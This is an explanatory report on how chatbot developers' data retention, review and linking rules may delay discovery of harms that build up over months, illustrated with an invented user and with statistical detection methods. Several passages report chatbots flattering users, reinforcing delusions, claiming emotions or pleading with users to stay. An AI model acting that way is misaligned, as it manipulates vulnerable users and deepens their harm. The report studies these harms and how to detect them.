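# Privacy limits on reviewing chatbot conversations and the late discovery of cumulative harms

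## Harms that build up over many conversations, and what a developer can see of them

People use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for work and practical advice, and many also use them for company or to talk through their troubles. The developers, the companies that build and run these chatbots (OpenAI for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude), receive every message. They also restrict their staff's use of the messages, with rules on who may read them, how long the company keeps them, and whether anyone may link what one person has written over time.

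In 2025 clinicians, journalists and support groups described users who had become delusional or dependent over weeks or months of chatbot use. Developers did not recognise this sooner, and one explanation is that their own privacy rules kept them from seeing it. Judging that explanation requires knowing what such a harm looks like in a developer's records and how a developer learns about its users.

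A conversation is one chat thread between a user and a chatbot, and a user may have hundreds. Cumulative harm develops over many conversations, none of which may look alarming on its own. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) describe a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. They stress that a person can get worse without any overtly unsafe text appearing on the screen. These users use the chatbot compulsively, sleep less, see fewer people, and narrow their attention to the chatbot. Emotional dependence can also grow gradually. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as intense need and craving, together with unhealthy submissiveness and habits of mind such as self-deception.

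### One user over ten weeks

Owen is an invented user, a surveyor who lives alone and opens about six conversations a week. In week one he asks for help with a spreadsheet of tide readings and mentions Sunday lunch at his sister's. In week two he asks whether tide tables contain patterns that textbooks have missed, and the chatbot calls this a good question and explains how oceanographers break a tide down into cycles. By week four he wants help writing up "a hypothesis" and mentions that he skipped football to work on it. In week five he asks, at three in the morning, how little sleep an adult can manage on. In week six he wants a kind way to tell his sister that he can't come on Sunday. In week seven he asks how to keep an idea confidential before publication. In week eight he calls the hypothesis "the result" and asks for a letter to a government hydrographer. In week nine he asks how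 to request unpaid leave. In week ten he asks how scientists whom nobody believed kept going, and he mentions no living person.

Someone who read only one of these conversations would see a man with a hobby, a poor sleeper, or an employee who wants some time off. Reading all sixty in order would show that he gradually became certain of an idea he had first raised as a question, and stopped mentioning the sister and the football team.

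Even that reader could not be sure, because a doctoral student in the last weeks of a thesis might leave much the same record. Morrin and Au Yeung's group make the general point that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, that two people can write similar things in very different states, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least. The full sequence gives grounds only for concern about Owen.

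Chat logs from real users also show harm spread across many short conversations. Moore, Anthis and colleagues obtained the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, or about 250 conversations per person on average, and the median conversation was 14 messages long. An automated labelling tool marked delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages, so a reader who opened a few of these conversations might well have worried. Owen is an extreme case, because none of his conversations looks worrying on its own. It is hard to know how many real users resemble him, because studies of this kind recruit people whose harm somebody has already noticed.

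The best evidence so far on how long such harms take to develop is weak. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports that affected people and their relatives or friends had sent to a support group, the Human Line Project. Among the reports that gave a figure, the median length of chatbot use was 12 months (64 reports) and the median length of symptoms was 4 months (84 reports). Social isolation appeared in 56.8% of all the reports. These are unverified accounts from people who came forward to report harm, and the researchers offer them as an early signal that cannot show how common the harm is or whether chatbots caused it. Still, the accounts suggest that it is more realistic to measure the timescale in months than in days.

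### From a typed message to a recognised pattern

The developer can't learn anything about Owen's ten weeks of conversations unless it stores them. The retention period is how long a developer keeps a conversation before deleting it. If each stored conversation carries an account identifier, the developer can also join the conversations from one account to measure change over time, which is called user-level linking.

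Next, an automated model called a classifier labels messages or conversations, for example as showing signs of self-harm. A classifier for self-harm would not flag anything Owen wrote. Staff select flagged conversations for a closer look. These go either to software that summarises them or to human review, in which a person at the developer or a contractor reads the text.

Anthropic has used a version of this path that addresses harms whose individual parts look harmless. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A model first summarises each interaction, then summarises those summaries, usually for a single user, and grades the result for likely harm. Staff use the grade to choose which cases to check against the original text. The second layer is needed because a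 single request to click a button on a website looks the same whether it is an honest test or one of thousands in a scheme to defraud advertisers. Owen's case has the same structure, although the monitor was built to find fraud and other misuse, and a click farm is much easier to define than a hardening belief.

They also explain that people do not read the traffic that no classifier flags because doing so would raise privacy concerns and there is too much of it. The volume would be a problem even without the privacy concerns. Morrin and Soundararajan's group cites a figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. If each of them held one conversation a week and a reader spent one minute on it, reading them all would take 15 million hours a week, which is full-time work for 375,000 people.

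In the last step, somebody has to judge that a number of separate cases are instances of one thing. The detection lag is the time between a harm becoming common and the developer recognising it as a pattern. A company's documents may show when the developer recognised the pattern, but it is much harder to date when the harm became common. Morrin and Soundararajan's group say that no surveillance data existed for the harms they studied, and only 86 of their 185 reports gave the month the harm began.

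Another difficulty would remain even with better record-keeping. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a paper from Microsoft, that a developer cannot monitor psychological harm directly, because it may emerge over repeated interactions and depends on circumstances in the user's life that the logs do not contain. Studies that follow users can measure the harm, but only after it has accumulated. Akpinar and colleagues therefore propose counting risk factors in the chatbot's replies, such as claims to have emotions or pleas to the user to stay. Such a count can show that a chatbot behaves in ways that might hurt people, but it cannot show what has happened to a particular user, such as that Owen has stopped seeing his sister.

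### Why people confide, and why the limits exist

Developers could shorten parts of this path by storing more and reading more. They hold back largely because of what people type.

Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months for at least one social, emotional or personal purpose. This is a broad count, since the purposes included amusement. Within the group, 39% had told a chatbot things they would not tell other people, or roughly one in ten adult internet users. Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the survey, based the figures for this group on 1,000 respondents in May 2026, with a margin of error of 3.68 percentage points.

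Respondents seem to be drawn to chatbots less by trust in confidentiality than by relief at not facing another person. Only 31% of the group had much trust that their chats were private. One called the chatbot a place to "vent my suicidal feelings without fear of judgment or action". An experiment at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, from before ChatGPT, is consistent with this. Nearly 300 participants confided equally intimate things to chatbots and to researchers posing as priests, Mother Jones (2025) reports. Although they trusted the humans more, they were less afraid of being judged by the chatbot.

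Stanford University (2026) reports research in which companion chatbot users who were more willing to share sensitive information tended to have lower well-being. This correlation doesn't show whether unhappy people confide more or confiding in a chatbot makes people unhappier. Either way, the messages from which a developer could learn most about cumulative harm are likely to be the ones users would least want a stranger to read.

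OpenAI's chief executive defends the limits on these grounds in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025). He compares talking to an AI with talking to a doctor or a lawyer, which society protects as privileged, and argues that conversations with AI need the same protection. He says OpenAI is developing security features to keep users' data private even from its own employees. Automated systems would still monitor for serious misuse, and the gravest risks, such as a threat to someone's life, might go to human review. Owen's conversations would not come close to qualifying for that review.

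### The claim in three parts

The claim that privacy limits delay the discovery of cumulative harm combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

- Limits on reading hide meaning. If staff may not see the text, they may still have the number of messages and the hour of each. Owen's record would show a man who writes more than he used to, and later at night. It would not show that "a hypothesis" had turned into "the result".
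- Limits on retention hide duration. Suppose the developer deletes conversations after 30 days. At the end of week ten its oldest record of Owen dates from the end of week six. It holds the letter to the hydrographer, but the Sunday lunch and the first idle question about tide tables are gone, and with them any sign that he has changed.
- Limits on linking hide accumulation. Suppose instead that the developer keeps all sixty conversations and lets staff read them, but removes the account identifiers. The conversations now lie scattered among millions of others. Each is ordinary, and nobody can put them back in order.

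A privacy limit delays discovery only if, without it, somebody would have looked at the conversations and understood what they saw. Owen's ten weeks of conversations could be stored complete, linked and open to staff, and still go unread because no classifier had a label for them and no employee had thought to ask. So each part of the claim raises the question of what the limit conceals, and the harder question of whether lifting it would have shortened the detection lag.

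### Discovering a pattern and helping one person

Detecting a cumulative harm can mean learning that it exists among a developer's users, or learning that it is happening to a particular user, such as Owen. A change that makes one kind of detection easier may not help with the other.

A developer can discover a pattern without knowing users' names. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that sorts conversations into groups by theme and writes a description of each group. Analysts see only the descriptions, and only for groups above a minimum number of users or conversations. Such a tool might show that thousands of conversations were about protecting a secret discovery. It is designed to keep analysts from seeing individual users, although Anthropic allows a restricted safety team to trace a worrying group to particular accounts.

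A safeguard can help one person without showing the developer the wider pattern. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) mentions research into how the chatbot can still respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. That could protect the user without any employee learning of the case. Unless someone also counted such cases, OpenAI would know no more than before about how many there were.

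The two tasks also need different things from the data. An estimate for a whole population can tolerate a fair number of misread conversations, and it can wait a month. Help for Owen has to be right about his case and arrive while he is still answering his sister's messages. It also depends on linking his conversations, which a population estimate can partly do without. If questions about secret discoveries rose from one conversation in 10,000 to one in 1,000, unlinked records would show the rise but not whether many people had asked once or a few people were asking every night, which matters a great deal for a cumulative harm.

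A developer that knows of a pattern can still help individual users by changing the chatbot. OpenAI gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and announces that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT in August 2025 might have taken this for play and subtly reinforced it, and the company was preparing an update that would make the chatbot explain the danger and recommend rest. Such a change helps everyone who writes a message like this, and nobody at the company has to find out who they are. But it would not help Owen, because it depends on a single startling message and he never writes one.

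## What chat data is kept, who may read it, and what the law allows

A developer could read Owen's sixty conversations in order only if it had kept them. OpenAI would have done so if Owen used ChatGPT on its default settings. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, regular and archived chats stay in the account until the user deletes them, so all ten weeks of conversations would still be there a year later, along with any earlier ones.

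### How long developers keep chats

The retention period changes when a user deletes a chat, opens a temporary one or lets the company train on it. The periods for Claude come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Google deletes a user's activity in Gemini, its chatbot, after 18 months by default. The other Gemini periods in the table come from the privacy page Google (2025) published that March. An automated assessment by Terms.Law (2026) still listed them in June 2026.

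| Kind of chat | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved, default settings | Until the user deletes it | As long as Anthropic reasonably needs it; the user can delete it at any time | 18 months, unless the user changes the period |
| Deleted by the user | Up to 30 days more, or longer for security or legal reasons | Up to 30 days more, or longer for legal reasons, disputes or policy violations | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have read |
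| Temporary, or with history switched off | Up to 30 days, for safety purposes | Up to 30 days on organisations' accounts, unless flagged | Up to 72 hours |
| Flagged by automated safety systems | Longer than 30 days where security or legal obligations require it | Text for up to 2 years, classifier scores for up to 7 years | Human reviewers may help with safety even when history is off |
| Used to improve the model | Copies already separated from the account can outlast deletion | Up to 5 years, in de-identified form | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have read |

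Ordinary saved chats are therefore kept long enough to show a change over ten weeks. A 30-day limit matters for people who delete their chats or use temporary ones, and a growing delusion could lead someone to do either. Suppose that in week seven, when Owen asks how to keep an idea confidential, he also switches to temporary chats. Two months after week ten, OpenAI would probably still have the chats from the first six weeks, in which he seems only to have a hobby and sleep badly, but not the later ones, in which "a hypothesis" became "the result".

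Copies that the companies keep for training or quality review have a different weakness, which is that they don't show which chats came from the same person. Google says that it stores reviewed chats separately, with no connection to the user's Google account. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* describes removing the link to the user's ID before anyone reviews a chat for training. Such a copy can preserve Owen's whole letter to the hydrographer for years, but a reviewer couldn't use it to find the conversation about Sunday lunch. A company could keep one person's chats together by replacing the account name with a random code, but Anthropic doesn't mention doing this.

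Anthropic's longest retention period, seven years, applies to the scores given to chats that its automated systems flag as breaking its usage policy. Seven years of scores could show gradual change very well, but they accumulate only for people whose chats are flagged, and Owen's questions about tides and unpaid leave break no rule.

### Business accounts and zero data retention

The table describes personal accounts. When an employer or school pays for the chatbot, the organisation is the customer and gets stronger limits. OpenAI does not train on business customers' content by default, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. On the Enterprise and Edu plans, the organisation's administrators also decide how long to keep chats. Anthropic offers business customers a log of each time its staff view their content, and staff need a published reason code for each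 view, according to its *Access Transparency*. The log does not include automated safety processing.

Other users reach a model through a different company's app, which sends their messages through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one company's software use another's model. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days to watch for abuse, and these logs may hold prompts, replies and classifier results. If Owen had confided in a companion app built this way, OpenAI might have had a month of his messages at most, and only the app's maker could have kept all ten weeks. The 30-day scenario applies to these users, who may include some of the people who depend most on a chatbot for company.

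Zero data retention shortens the record further. Under this arrangement, the developer does not store a customer's prompts and responses after answering. OpenAI grants it to business customers who apply, and those customers become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. One exception is images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material.

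Under zero data retention, safety classifiers can still examine a message while the model is answering it, but they can't compare it with one from last week. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for zero-retention customers examine each interaction individually, while some serious risks appear only across several. The company is testing Private Safety Processing, an automated check across interactions that doesn't show the text to its staff.

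Anthropic responded to the same difficulty by keeping more data. Since 9 June 2026 it has required business customers who want its most capable models, at first Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to accept 30 days of data storage, even if they previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one works, and that an espionage campaign may show only when software analyses many requests together. By default no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in defined circumstances, for instance after an automated flag, and a log that they can't alter records each viewing. Anthropic's *Covered Models* also describes a temporary exemption for some customers while the company prepares a system that lets them hold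 the monitoring data themselves.

Both companies have therefore accepted in writing that judging messages one at a time misses some misuse, such as hacking, where the customer or an intruder is the danger. Thirty days may be enough to catch someone trying variants of a prompt, but the symptoms that relatives and affected users reported to the Human Line Project lasted a median of four months.

### The court order of 2025

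For part of 2025 OpenAI had to keep chats that it would normally have deleted. The New York Times was suing the company over its use of the newspaper's articles, and on 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output as possible evidence. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, including chats that users had deleted, and API customers without zero data retention. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or customers with zero data retention, since OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

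The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In an October update, OpenAI said it would keep a limited set of data from April to September because the newspaper was still demanding it. The data starts in April, before the order, presumably because chats that users had deleted in the previous 30 days were still on OpenAI's systems in mid-May.

For about four and a half months, then, one of these privacy limits largely did not apply to American consumers. It's hard to see how that could have helped anyone notice cumulative harm. OpenAI kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open, and it barred any use except meeting legal obligations. Although the company held more text than its policy allowed, its safety researchers had nothing more to study.

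### Who may read a chat, and when

OpenAI lists four reasons its authorised staff and outside contractors may open a consumer's content: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help with a support request or a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve the model's performance unless the user has opted out. It logs and monitors all such access. Probably few users know that clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply may send the whole conversation to OpenAI for training, even if they have opted out. Owen could do this in week eight by clicking thumbs-up on a flattering answer.

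Anthropic lets a small number of people involved in training see chats from users who have allowed it. It may also use conversations that its safety classifiers flag to enforce its policies, improve its safety models or do safety research, whatever the user chose about training. Google sends some Gemini chats to human reviewers, and Google (2026) says reviewers may still help protect users and the public when a user has turned off the setting that keeps activity.

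Meta told Fortune (2025) that it generally limits the personal information its contractors see, but that those working on projects to personalise its AI may see certain personal information.

Trained reviewers can also read a person's messages for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes alerts for parents who have linked their account to a teenager's. OpenAI may alert these parents in rare cases when its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. OpenAI is therefore willing to judge a young person's state of mind from their chats. But these alerts are meant for acute danger, and a slow withdrawal from family and friends would be unlikely to trigger one.

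None of OpenAI's four reasons mentions looking for harm that builds up in users. The fourth is probably broad enough to allow it, since a model that feeds delusions performs badly. OpenAI's privacy policy (2026) also lets the company strip chats of identifying details and use them for research or to analyse how people use its services. That would allow OpenAI to find out that it has many users like Owen, but it promises not to re-identify anyone from this data unless the law requires it.

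### Project Lily

On 14 September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors who read a stream of real ChatGPT prompts under the fourth reason. Cox (2026) based the report, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, on leaked internal documents and prompts he saw himself. The material can include whole conversations. One person who works with the prompts told him that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their chats.

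The contractors briefly summarise what the user was trying to do, then criticise several versions of the chatbot's reply and rate them from one to seven, according to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which relays 404 Media's findings. They mark down excess emojis, flattery and replies in which ChatGPT passes itself off as human. ChatGPT is allowed to say that it found some information, but it is marked down for a phrase like "as a chef, I like to", an example given in Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. The reviewers don't check facts beyond obvious mistakes, and the project is separate from the manual checks for users who may be about to hurt someone. One contractor, who earned more than $50 an hour, called the work very rote and said the guidelines kept changing and sometimes contradicted one another.

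Before the contractors read the conversations, OpenAI removes usernames and uses a model called Privacy Filter to strip out names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. OpenAI told 404 Media that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and details that are personal only in certain contexts, particularly in short conversations. In many of the conversations, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote secret.

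*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that contractors see a "user memories summary" with each prompt, which can reveal the user's earlier dealings with ChatGPT and rough location. In Owen's case, it might describe him as a surveyor who lives alone, is interested in tides and is working on a hypothesis. A contractor who read this with his week-eight letter to the hydrographer would know more about him than one who read only the letter. But such a summary describes a person at one moment, so it probably wouldn't record that Owen used to mention his sister. The contractor's task is also to score the reply.

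Any one reviewer is also unlikely to read two of Owen's conversations. If OpenAI picked conversations at random and 500 contractors each read ten an hour for 40 hours a week, they would read 200,000 a week. With 900 million weekly users, and only one conversation a week from each, the chance that any given conversation is read is 1 in 4,500. The chance that at least two of Owen's sixty are read is about 1 in 11,000, and two different contractors would probably read them. These assumptions are invented, apart from the number of users, but contractors would have to read orders of magnitude more conversations to change the result.

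Project Lily makes it hard to argue that privacy rules kept OpenAI's human readers away from ordinary chats. Chats on the Free, Plus and Pro plans are eligible for this review by default, and opting out does not withdraw earlier chats. Tom's Hardware found that OpenAI's notice about human review for model improvement was at least two years old, so OpenAI had claimed the right to read chats for this purpose before the reports of 2025. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review, for users who have turned on the setting that allows it.

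The contractors' ratings may still protect people like Owen. A contractor who gives a low score to a reply that overpraises his tide tables helps train the chatbot to praise less, which Akpinar and colleagues would count as reducing a risk factor. But the contractors judge the quality of answers one conversation at a time, so this can happen without anyone at OpenAI learning that some users lose touch with reality over several months.

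### May a developer infer a user's state of mind?

To detect that Owen is getting worse, a developer would have to store and read his chats, then draw a conclusion about his mental health and attach it to his account. In Europe, the law makes this second step difficult.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people in the EU who use a chatbot, wherever its developer is based. Three of the principles in Article 5 bear on the problem:

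- Purpose limitation: a company must collect personal data for specified and explicit purposes, and may not reuse the data in ways incompatible with them.
- Data minimisation: it may process only the data that it needs for the purpose.
- Storage limitation: it may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires.

None of these principles sets a fixed retention period or forbids linking one person's chats. A developer could name detecting slow harm as a purpose, show that this requires several months of linked conversations, and delete them afterwards. The principles are harder to meet for a company that wants to keep everything in case it proves useful. With suitable safeguards, Article 5 also treats reuse for research and statistics as compatible with the original purpose and allows longer storage for those ends.

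Article 9 is a bigger obstacle because it prohibits processing data about health, including mental health, unless one of a closed list of exceptions applies. Owen never mentions an illness, but his chats probably still contain such data under two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the court held that Article 9 covers data from which somebody can deduce sensitive facts. In a case about Meta in 2023, it added that the protection applies even if the deduction is wrong or the company did not mean to make it. On that reasoning, the label "possible delusion" on Owen's account would be health data even if he were a healthy student finishing a thesis.

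The developer would then need an exception, and the most obvious is explicit consent. OpenAI could ask every new user for permission to watch for signs of a decline in mental health, and the exception would cover those who agreed. But many of those at risk might refuse, and a user who already believed he was guarding a discovery would have a new reason to do so.

Another exception allows processing to protect someone's vital interests, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of giving consent. It would be hard to claim this of Owen in week eight, since he goes to work and writes letters.

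A third exception covers reasons of substantial public interest, but a company must base its use on a specific EU or national law. The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, has one. Its Data Protection Act 2018 allows processing without consent to protect a person at risk from physical, mental or emotional harm, if asking for consent would defeat the purpose or isn't reasonable. If the person is an adult, the company must also have reasonable cause to suspect that they need care and support and can't protect themselves because of those needs. This might cover someone in an obvious crisis, but it would be hard to justify applying it to all of a chatbot's users to find out which are at risk.

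There is also an exception for research and statistics, which again requires a basis in law and safeguards. It helps a developer that wants to count how many conversations show signs of delusion, but is little help to one that wants to contact Owen. European law therefore makes it much easier to discover a pattern than to find the people in it. The GDPR does not apply to a truly anonymous count, although the analysis that produces the count must still comply.

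Companies must also tell users how their data is used. Constantin cites *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that the duty to inform people arises when their data is collected, whether or not the eventual recipient can identify them. The case concerned the parallel rules for EU institutions, but Constantin applies it to Project Lily, arguing that users must be informed even if a contractor can't tell who wrote a prompt. Italy's data-protection regulator has fined OpenAI €15 million, including €9 million for processing personal data without an adequate legal basis.

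The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. Its federal health-privacy rules bind hospitals, insurers and the firms that work for them, and ordinarily do not cover a chatbot that someone uses at home. Some states have filled part of the gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, defines consumer health data to include mental-health information that an algorithm infers from data unrelated to health. The act treats inferring this information as collecting it, so a company needs the consumer's consent unless the collection is necessary to provide a product or service the consumer has asked for. A developer could reasonably argue that detecting a user's decline is necessary because a chatbot that can't do so is not safe to provide. Relying on that argument would be risky, however, because consumers can sue under the Washington law. Nevada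 has a similar law but does not give consumers that right.

Other American laws require operators to make some inferences about a user's mind. New York requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm in what users write, and to refer those users to crisis services. California adopted a similar duty in 2025, with annual reports to the state from 2027. A person can express suicidal thoughts in a single message, but neither law requires operators to track a belief that hardens over ten weeks.

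### Facebook's suicide detection in Europe

Facebook faced a simpler version of this choice in 2017, when it introduced software that scanned posts and live videos for signs that someone might be suicidal. The software passed likely cases to human reviewers, who could send the person information about support or contact the emergency services. In November 2017 the company announced that it would extend the system to most of the world but not to the EU, although the GDPR did not come into force until May 2018 and no regulator had ruled the system illegal.

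The exclusion became partial in November 2020. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, which belongs to the same company, announced that both services would begin using the technology in the EU. It could make posts about suicide and self-harm less visible and remove some of them automatically. Unlike elsewhere, it would not send them to reviewers who could offer help or call an ambulance. Mosseri said the company was discussing this with Ireland's data-protection regulator, which supervises it in the EU. Meta may have changed the arrangement since then.

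In Europe, Facebook held back the part of its system that could have reached a particular person. Its software could act on a post as content under the company's rules. But referring the post's author to a reviewer as someone who might be suicidal treats a named individual as ill or in danger, which is where Article 9 applies most clearly. A chatbot developer would face the same limit. It could probably train its model to answer Owen more soberly in Europe without great legal difficulty, but it would need explicit consent or a law made for the purpose to keep a list of users who seem to be losing touch with reality.

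Facebook's case also shows how legal risk can have the same effect as a ban. The company stayed out of Europe because of its own reading of the rules. A regulator can fine a company for an unlawful inference about a user's health, but until American states began to legislate, a company that never looked for warning signs faced little comparable risk.

### What the law forbids and what companies have chosen

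Few of the limits are direct legal prohibitions. The clearest one bars labelling an identified European user as mentally unwell without consent or a specific law that permits it. Washington and Nevada come close to the same prohibition but allow what the service requires. The 30-day deletion of chats that a user has erased also has some legal basis, because the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased without undue delay. OpenAI applies the same period worldwide, even where no law requires it.

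Most of the rest is company policy. Developers decide how long to keep temporary chats, whether to unlink chats from accounts before review, and which customers may have zero data retention. They can reverse these decisions quickly. Anthropic withdrew zero data retention from its strongest models within a single product launch because it was worried about hackers, and OpenAI reserves the right to do the same for individual customers when it needs to investigate severe risks. A developer equally worried about slow psychological harm could have lengthened retention for that reason, at least outside Europe, and explained the change to its users.

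A longer retention period would have made no difference for Owen, who had a saved history on a personal account. OpenAI already had the text, was allowed to read it unless he had opted out, and was paying people to read chats like his. Its instructions to those readers were about tone, flattery and emojis. Outside Europe, Washington and Nevada, little in the law would have stopped it from asking them about something else.

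## Why examining one conversation at a time hides a slow harm

Even if OpenAI had asked its contractors to look for users who were losing touch with reality, they would still have read one conversation at a time, and each of Owen's looks ordinary. Professionals who assess risk have run into the same problem. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, cite a British government analysis of reviews into domestic homicides. In six of the reviews, practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together. In some cases, each police assessment had covered only the latest reported incident.

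*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that safety research on chatbots has concentrated on risks visible at a single moment.

Some simple calculations show how much a developer misses by reviewing conversations one at a time. The numbers are invented for illustration unless a source is named.

### Weak signals

Suppose a classifier scores every conversation for signs of delusion, and that the scores follow a bell curve and are independent of one another. Harmless conversations score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them score between −1 and 1. A harmed user's conversations score 0.5 on average, with the same spread. The two groups overlap so much that a single score is weak evidence of which group a conversation belongs to.

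The developer flags every conversation that scores above 3, and each user has 30 conversations.

- A harmless conversation has a 0.135% chance of scoring above 3.
- For a harmed user's conversation the limit is only 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the chance is 0.62%.
- The chance that a harmed user gets through all 30 conversations without a flag is 0.9938 to the power of 30, or 83%. The other 17% of harmed users are flagged at least once.
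- For a harmless user the chance of no flag is 0.99865 to the power of 30, or 96%, so 4% are flagged by mistake.

The developer could lower the limit to 2. It would then flag 87% of harmed users, but also half of everyone else.

Averaging works much better because the random highs and lows in a user's scores partly cancel out. If the developer links each user's 30 scores and takes their mean, the standard deviation of that mean is 1 divided by the square root of 30, or 0.18. A limit of 0.32 on the mean again wrongly flags 4% of unharmed users. Harmed users' means centre on 0.5, about one standard deviation above the limit, so about 84% of them exceed it.

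The classifier and the conversations are the same in both cases, so the rise from 17% to 84% comes entirely from linking each user's conversations. A developer loses this gain when it analyzes transcripts one at a time, as Anthropic has done in some of its research.

### Correlated scores and uneven use

One user's scores are unlikely to be independent. A novelist who drafts scenes about secret discoveries will score a little high in most conversations, and averaging the scores won't remove that bias.

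Suppose any two scores from the same user have a weak correlation of 0.1. The variance of the mean of n scores is then (1 + (n − 1) × 0.1) / n. For 30 scores this gives a standard deviation of 0.36, twice the earlier figure, so the 30 scores carry about as much information as eight independent ones. If the developer overlooked the correlation and kept the limit on the mean at 0.32, it would wrongly flag 19% of unharmed users. To keep false alarms at 4%, it has to raise the limit to 0.63, which catches only 36% of harmed users. Even with an unlimited number of conversations per user, it would catch only 43% at that false alarm rate.

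Akpinar and colleagues ran their detectors on 705 real conversations from people who had reported harm, and found that risk factors were strongly clustered. Once a chatbot's reply had shown a risk factor, the next reply was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as the average reply to show the same one. The lowest figure was for claims to have emotions and the highest was for pleas to the user to stay. These figures compare neighbouring replies within one conversation, so they don't measure how strongly a user's separate conversations are correlated. Still, they make independence a poor assumption.

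Comparing users with their own past distinguishes Owen, whose scores have changed, from the novelist, who has always scored high. If the developer also has 30 conversations from before the harm began, it can subtract the user's old mean score from the new one to remove any long-standing tendency. With the same correlation of 0.1 and the same 4% false alarm rate, it now catches 61% of harmed users. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) likewise recommends that studies of slow harm collect suitable baselines and repeat their assessments. A developer therefore needs conversations from before anything went wrong to detect the change, even though they look the least worth keeping.

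Uneven use causes a different problem. Some of the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months, while many other users open a chatbot only now and then. The table shows how the illustration changes with the number of conversations. In the last column, the developer sets a separate limit for each row so that each one wrongly flags 4% of harmless users.

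| Conversations per user | Harmed users with at least one flag | Harmless users with at least one flag | Harmed users caught by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0.7% | 26% |
| 30 | 17% | 4% | 84% |
| 30, correlation 0.1 | 16% | 4% | 36% |
| 300 | 85% | 33% | Nearly all |

Flagging single conversations mostly picks out heavy users. A third of harmless users with 300 conversations are flagged at least once, compared with 3% of harmed users with only five. A developer that judged users by whether they had ever been flagged would therefore worry about the wrong people. Averaging across each user's conversations avoids this only if the limit depends on how many conversations the user has. A limit of 0.32, which suits users with 30 conversations, would wrongly flag 24% of harmless users with five.

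In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) encountered the same effect within single conversations. In part of their analysis, they counted a conversation as showing an emotional cue if any one message did. They note that this can produce more false positives in long conversations, so they ran a further analysis to adjust for length.

All these calculations also assume that the score measures something related to harm. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a model's estimate of a person's psychological state from text is only a weak approximation that depends on context, and averaging more scores won't help if they measure the wrong thing.

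### Detecting a change as it happens

Averaging 30 conversations also assumes that the developer knows which 30 to use. If the harm began last month, two years of earlier conversations will dilute it. Factories have a similar problem when a machine drifts slightly out of adjustment at an unknown time, and their engineers often keep a running total called a cumulative sum.

To apply this to chats, the developer would subtract 0.5 from each new score and add the result to the user's total. If the total fell below zero, it would reset to zero, and if it passed 5, the developer would flag the user. Ordinary scores keep pulling the total back towards zero. When scores are slightly high for a long time, the total tends to climb, even if no single score is remarkable.

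The statistics textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the cumulative sum with a simple limit of three standard deviations on each measurement. Both versions detect falls as well as rises. After the average shifts by half a standard deviation, the simple limit takes an average of 155 measurements to raise an alarm, while the cumulative sum takes 38. At Owen's rate of six conversations a week, the simple limit would take about six months and the cumulative sum about six weeks. The cumulative sum also raises fewer false alarms, averaging one every 465 measurements compared with one every 370.

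The simple limit detects large changes faster. After a shift of three standard deviations, it takes two measurements on average, while the cumulative sum takes 2.57, so engineers often run both. A developer could do the same, using single-conversation flags for acute crises and running totals for slow change. The textbook's figures depend on independent measurements and on knowing the normal average and spread. A factory can measure the average and spread beforehand, but a developer would have to estimate them for each user.

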